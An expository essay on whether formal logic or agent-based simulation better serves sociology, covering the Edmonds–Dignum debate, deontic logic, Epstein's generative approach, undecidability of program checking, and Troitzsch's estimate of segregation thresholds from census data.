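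As *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) points out, several mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern, so a simulation shows only that one of them is enough to produce it. Even if a monitor recognised contagion in a simulated panic, that would not show that contagion caused a real one.

Istrate's proposal is less ambitious than a universal language, since he asks for several logical frameworks and for formalisations of the various notions of mechanism. The four versions of the bank run suit this approach because each answers a question that the others can't, but they also conflict. In the coalition model, any two depositors who wait can keep the bank open. In the causal model, a bank with bad loans fails even if all four wait. They conflict because "failed" means running out of money today in the first model and being unable to pay everyone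 in the end in the second. Anyone who used both models for the same bank would need to notice this difference. Agreeing on when each basic statement counts as true would prevent such conflicts, and would be a much smaller task than devising a general logic of mechanisms.

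## Logic or simulation as the formal tool for sociology

Some researchers who simulate societies doubt that new logics are worth devising. The dispute became public at a workshop in 2002. Dignum, Edmonds and Sonenberg (2004) recall in *The Use of Logic in Agent-Based Social Simulation* that Bruce Edmonds attacked "empty" logic papers without results, while Rosaria Conte defended the use of logic as an attempt to build a much-needed social theory. The argument was the starting point for a special section of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* in 2004. The editors had invited papers on the weaknesses of logic as well as its uses, but every paper they published was in favour of it.

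### Papers that infer nothing

In *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful*, Edmonds describes a kind of paper that had become traditional in research on multi-agent systems, which are programs made up of many interacting software agents. Such a paper presents a new logic and shows that it can represent a few examples, but does not derive anything substantial from the axioms or use them to build or explain a system. Edmonds compares this to describing a simulation without running it.

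Writers of such papers often argue that their logic can express something important, which Edmonds considers a very weak merit. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell showed early in the twentieth century that a good deal of mathematics can be written in classical predicate logic, and mathematicians can embed any known formal system in set theory. These older systems can therefore express whatever a new logic can. The new logic can only be more convenient, as a modern programming language is more convenient than a Turing machine, and people have to use it to find out whether it is.

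No single formula of coalition logic can express "three quarters of the workforce walk out" for workforces of every size, though set theory can in one line. Logicians accept the smaller language because an algorithm can decide which of its formulas are satisfiable, which no algorithm can do for set theory. So Istrate needs a language that is rich enough for sociology but small enough for a computer to check.

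### The overdrawn account

Frank Dignum and Liz Sonenberg, who both use logic in their work on software agents, replied with a dialogue, *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS*. In it, Dignum recalls a problem from his doctoral research on databases. A bank lets a customer overdraw by at most $100 and charges monthly interest on the debt. If the customer already owes $100 when the interest is due, the program cannot add it to the debt without breaking the limit, and it cannot force the customer to pay some other way.

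Database programs at the time checked whether the data were consistent with the constraints and had to halt if they were not, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a constraint requires a customer's debt to be within the limit, but according to the data it is not. From "the debt is within the limit" we can infer "the debt is within the limit or the customer lives on the moon". Since the debt is not within the limit, we can then infer that the customer lives on the moon.

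Dignum solved the problem with *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation. In its usual semantics, O φ means that φ is true at every ideal world, and the actual world need not be ideal. "O (the debt is within the limit)" is therefore consistent with a debt of $105. The program enters a non-ideal state, for which its designer can specify a remedy, such as asking the customer for the money. Sociologists also need to describe broken norms without contradiction. If a union requires everyone to walk out but Dan stays, writing the rule as "Dan walks out" would contradict "Dan stays", whereas "O (Dan walks out)" is consistent with it.

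Dignum concedes that first-order logic would have been enough, but says it would not have given him the concepts of an ideal state and a violation, which helped him find the solution. He accepts Edmonds's view that the choice of a logic is pragmatic, and argues that a logic can be useful by suggesting the right concepts. He also explains that logicians keep extending their systems to meet needs like his. He soon had to know which constraint a customer had broken and how many times, and the deontic logic then available could not distinguish these cases.

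These recollections describe a logic being used on a real problem, which is what Edmonds asked for, but they come from one researcher, so they do not show that another tool would have failed. In *Comments on "A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness of Logic in MAS"*, Edmonds calls Dignum in many ways an ideal person to answer him. The two still disagreed about whether the empty papers do harm. Edmonds thought that logics of belief, desire and intention had become popular without evidence that they helped to solve real problems, and had perhaps wasted many researchers' time. Dignum replied that the shortcomings of those logics had prompted better ones, including one that led to a working programming language for agents.

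The two sides were closer on sociology. Dignum and Sonenberg think logic is probably most useful for systems designed for a specific task, such as managing business transactions. They agree with Edmonds that using it to simulate people who learn and adapt seems premature.

### Time, semantics, context and numbers

Edmonds also listed four things that the logics of agents usually left out, and more recent logics have supplied some of them.

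One objection was that logic left out time. A logic without time can describe only a single moment or what never changes, so it cannot describe how wanting to go for a walk tomorrow leads somebody to cancel tomorrow's meeting today, or how a belief sometimes alters a desire. This objection was too broad even in 2002, when ATL already had operators for "always" and "until". It still applies to some new work. Troquard's formulas for how one person assists another (2025) do not indicate when anybody tries, and Wang's operator for inability (2026) covers a single step.

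Edmonds found it strange that papers on the meaning of new operators concentrated on axioms and neglected *semantics*, the rules that determine where a formula is true. He wanted a logic whose models were the possible histories of a system of agents. His criticism no longer holds. Chen and Ju (2025) describe several kinds of models for each of eight coalition logics. Gaudou and colleagues wrote Schelling's model of segregation in a dynamic logic that comes close to what Edmonds wanted. Its worlds can be arrangements of the board, and its programs lead from one arrangement to the next.

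Edmonds objected that logicians assume all reasoning takes place in one setting, although people's norms and goals depend on where they are. This objection mostly stands. The logics of "counts as" and of acceptance give a limited answer by labelling each statement with an institution, but the coalition logics of 2024 to 2026 have nothing similar. Modellers still have to find out for themselves which circumstances matter.

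Many logics leave out numbers because a logic that includes arithmetic cannot have complete axioms. Kurt Gödel proved that no workable set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic. Edmonds thinks completeness is the wrong goal, since nobody will ever prove everything about a complicated system. Catta and colleagues' first-order coalition logic (2025) fits his criticism, as it has complete axioms and no arithmetic. But the version of Strategy Logic that Maubert and colleagues used for auctions (2021) has numerical values, and probabilistic model checkers routinely calculate with numbers.

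His main complaint, about logics that nobody uses, is partly out of date. He thought a logic could be justified either by its theorems or by the problems it solves. Wang and Dou (2026) met the first standard by proving that infinitely many coalition logics lie between two known ones, and solvers have found new theorems about voting rules, which have obvious uses. Logics of how behaviour spreads through networks do worse by the second standard because, as *SoK* found, researchers hardly ever compare them with data.

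### A logic as the plan for a simulation

*Formal Systems ∧ Agent-Based Social Simulation = ⊥?* (Fasli, 2004) proposes using logic and simulation in turn. A logic specifies the agents, a programmer builds a simulation from the specification, and the results show where the logic needs correcting. If rules that looked sensible have bad effects on the simulated society, the researcher revises them and runs the simulation again.

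Fasli's own logic concerns people with roles in groups. A role brings *social commitments*. If i is committed to j to bring about φ, then i has an obligation to j and intends φ, j has the right to impose some sanction if i fails, and each believes all this and believes that the other does too. For example, John is a doctoral student who plays football on Sundays. On Friday his supervisor, Sandy, asks him to finish a paper by Monday. Sandy can hold up his progress if he doesn't finish the paper, and the team can exclude him if he doesn't play. He would rather risk exclusion, so he drops his commitment to play and tells the team, which forgives him.

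Fasli's logic allows teams to be lenient or to punish every lapse, but it does not show which policy keeps a team together. A simulation of many teams could show this, but she does not run one, and she acknowledges that Edmonds's criteria would exclude her paper. She also concedes that she had to describe the sequence of events in English ("On Friday morning"), although her logic has operators for time.

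Fasli's logic also shows the value of drawing inferences from axioms. One of its axioms implies that if someone prefers φ to ψ, they believe that φ is possible and do not believe that ψ is possible. Fasli wants to capture choices between things that cannot both happen. But by this axiom, a guest who is offered coffee or tea and prefers coffee does not believe that tea is possible. And because John prefers exclusion from the team to Sandy holding up his progress, he does not believe that Sandy might hold it up, so the threat cannot explain why he writes the paper.

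Reich (2004), in *Reasoning About Other Agents*, makes a narrower case for logic in the same special section. He argues that logical languages are particularly useful for representing agents who reason about one another's reasoning, as when Ann wonders what Ben knows about Cara.

### The simulation as the theory

Others think a simulation needs no separate logic. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, argues that an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow rules, is already deductive. The program starts from a given state and repeatedly applies rules of the form "if x, then y". Each step is an inference, so every state the program reaches is a theorem. This holds even when the program uses random numbers, because the computer calculates them by a fixed rule from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always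 produces the same run.

Epstein also shows how to write a social pattern as a formula. Two white and two black agents stand on a line with four positions. They are segregated in eight arrangements, since either colour can come first and the two agents of each colour can stand in either order. The formula for "segregated" joins descriptions of these eight arrangements with "or". With ten agents of each colour, the formula still exists but has about 26 trillion descriptions, so it would be easier to write a program that recognises the pattern.

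Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it". He thinks that explaining a pattern requires showing how plausible people following plausible rules could arrive at it. He criticizes economists and political scientists who are satisfied with showing that a pattern is a Nash equilibrium. In the strike, a full walkout is an equilibrium, but the workers never reach it if each waits to see two others leave first.

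Even a reachable equilibrium can take too long to matter. In a model of economic classes by Robert Axtell, Epstein and Peyton Young, the expected time to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. It is astronomical for more than a hundred agents who remember more than ten events. A proof that an equilibrium exists does not show how long agents take to reach it, whereas a simulation can show both a possible route and how long it takes.

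Epstein does not think that reproducing a pattern in a simulation is enough to explain it. A model might reproduce the settlements of the Anasazi with agents who stumble around backwards and blindfolded, but nobody would accept that as an explanation. If several plausible sets of rules produce the same pattern, researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as laboratory experiments on how people behave.

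Each run of a simulation proves a result for one starting state, one set of rules and one seed. One run can refute a general claim. In the street with five houses, for example, the colours separated although each resident wanted only one neighbour of the same colour, so separation does not require stronger preferences. But establishing a general claim takes a proof. A simulation can show that all hundred people riot when their thresholds run from 0 to 99. We can prove the same for crowds of every size by induction. If everyone with a threshold below k is rioting, there are k rioters, so the person with threshold k joins. Epstein grants that agent-based models are less general than theories of rational choice, but accepts this because they fit the data better.

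### What no program can check

Edmonds and Bryson (2004), in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, use logic to argue for experiment. They prove that no program can determine, for every program and formal specification, whether the program meets the specification. The proof relies on Turing's theorem that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop.

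1. Number all programs and all inputs. Whether each of the first nine programs stops on each of the first nine inputs can be recorded in a table of 81 zeros and ones.
2. Some program contains the correct table, and a formula that uses arithmetic can specify it, although we may not know what the entries are.
3. Suppose that a universal checker existed. We could write a program for each of the 2⁸¹ possible tables and feed them to the checker until one passed.
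4. The table that passed would tell us, for example, whether program 5 stops on input 9. The same method would work for any program and input, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

A similar argument shows that no program can produce, for every achievable specification, a program that meets it. Such problems arise even with very simple agents. In one of Edmonds and Bryson's examples, each agent has a store of tokens and a few fixed plans. It receives a token at every step, can give tokens away, and chooses its next plan by checking whether a certain store is empty. Groups of these agents can perform any computation, so no general method can answer every question about how they will behave.

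Edmonds and Bryson conclude that a program's intended behaviour is only a hypothesis about what it will do. They recommend publishing code with testable predictions and a record of the conditions under which those predictions have been tested.

The theorem allows proofs about particular programs, such as Parikh's about sharing a cake. It does not apply to a simulation with a fixed, finite number of possible states. The agents with tokens can accumulate any number of them, but Schelling's board has finitely many arrangements, so an algorithm could in principle check any claim about which of them the model can reach. In practice there are usually far too many to check. Experiments cannot prove that something is impossible, no matter how many runs it fails to occur in, and no experiment could have established Edmonds and Bryson's theorem.

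Their other argument, which is more relevant to sociologists, is that people adapt to a system once it is in use. For example, a program that detects fraud changes the kinds of fraud that people attempt. A proof about the program does not cover this, and neither does a simulation unless its fraudsters can change their methods.

### Estimating tolerance from a census

Proofs and simulations both start from assumptions about what people want. In *Axiomatic Theory and Simulation*, Troitzsch (2017) tries to estimate these wants from data, using the *non-statement view* from the philosophy of science. On this view, a theory is a class of structures, described by sets and functions, together with a claim about which real things have such a structure.

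Troitzsch introduces the idea with Robert Hooke's law of springs. Without any theory of springs, we can count the identical weights hanging from a spring (N) and measure how far it stretches (L). If two weights stretch it by 4 centimetres and three weights by 6, the ratio N/L is 0.5 in both cases. Hooke's law requires the ratio to be the same for every load up to some limit. We can treat the ratio as a property of the spring, its stiffness, only because of this law.

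In Troitzsch's version of Schelling's theory, a structure consists of city blocks, residents, the group each resident belongs to, points in time, and functions for where people live and how many of their neighbours belong to their group. A census can in principle supply all of these. The threshold, the share of similar neighbours that people want, corresponds to stiffness, because people can rarely state it as a number.

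The definition contains an error. Under one printed condition, people stay if their share of similar neighbours is above their threshold, but under the next they move if it is equal to or above it. No city with a resident above the threshold can satisfy both. The accompanying text correctly has people move if their share is below the threshold. The simulations ran the program, not the definition, so they could not reveal the error, which had no effect on the results. A model generator, like the one Kamps and Pólos used on Thompson's theory of organisations, could have detected it.

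No known formula connects the threshold with the amount of segregation, so Troitzsch ran 3,000 simulations with different thresholds, population densities and minority sizes, and fitted a curve to the results. The curve estimates a city's threshold from its segregation index, density and minority size, with a standard error of about five percentage points. The estimate is above 70 per cent for the New York region, which has a black-white segregation index of 81.5, and below 12 per cent for Tucson, which has an index of 36.9.

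The five-point error only measures how well the curve recovers thresholds from simulated cities. For a real city, the estimate assumes that Schelling's model is correct. If high rents or past discrimination keep groups apart, the method attributes their effect to people's preferences. One index for one city yields one threshold and leaves no data to test the model, whereas we can test a spring by adding another weight and checking that the stiffness stays the same. Troitzsch also calls it unrealistic to assume that both groups have the same threshold. If the thresholds differ, many pairs of them fit the same index. A better test would be to estimate the thresholds from one census and predict the next, much as Dozier used some Korean villages to predict others.

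In a later version of the model, people's thresholds, θ, change with the share of similar neighbours around them, φ:

new θ = (1 − ε)θ + εφ

The number ε sets how fast people learn. If ε is 0.1, someone who wants 30 per cent of their neighbours to be similar and lives where 90 per cent are will want 36 per cent at the next step. This adds a version of Coleman's downward arrow, from the neighbourhood to what its residents want. In one run, the threshold rose from 30 to 56 per cent for a large majority, but only to 38 per cent for a minority of one tenth. Troitzsch thinks this could explain why, in parts of Germany, majorities are intolerant where minorities are very small.

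But he points out that a more realistic model is also harder to refute, because most of the added quantities are difficult to measure. To distinguish this explanation from others, researchers would need to measure individual tolerance without relying on Schelling's model, and to repeat the measurement as neighbourhoods change.
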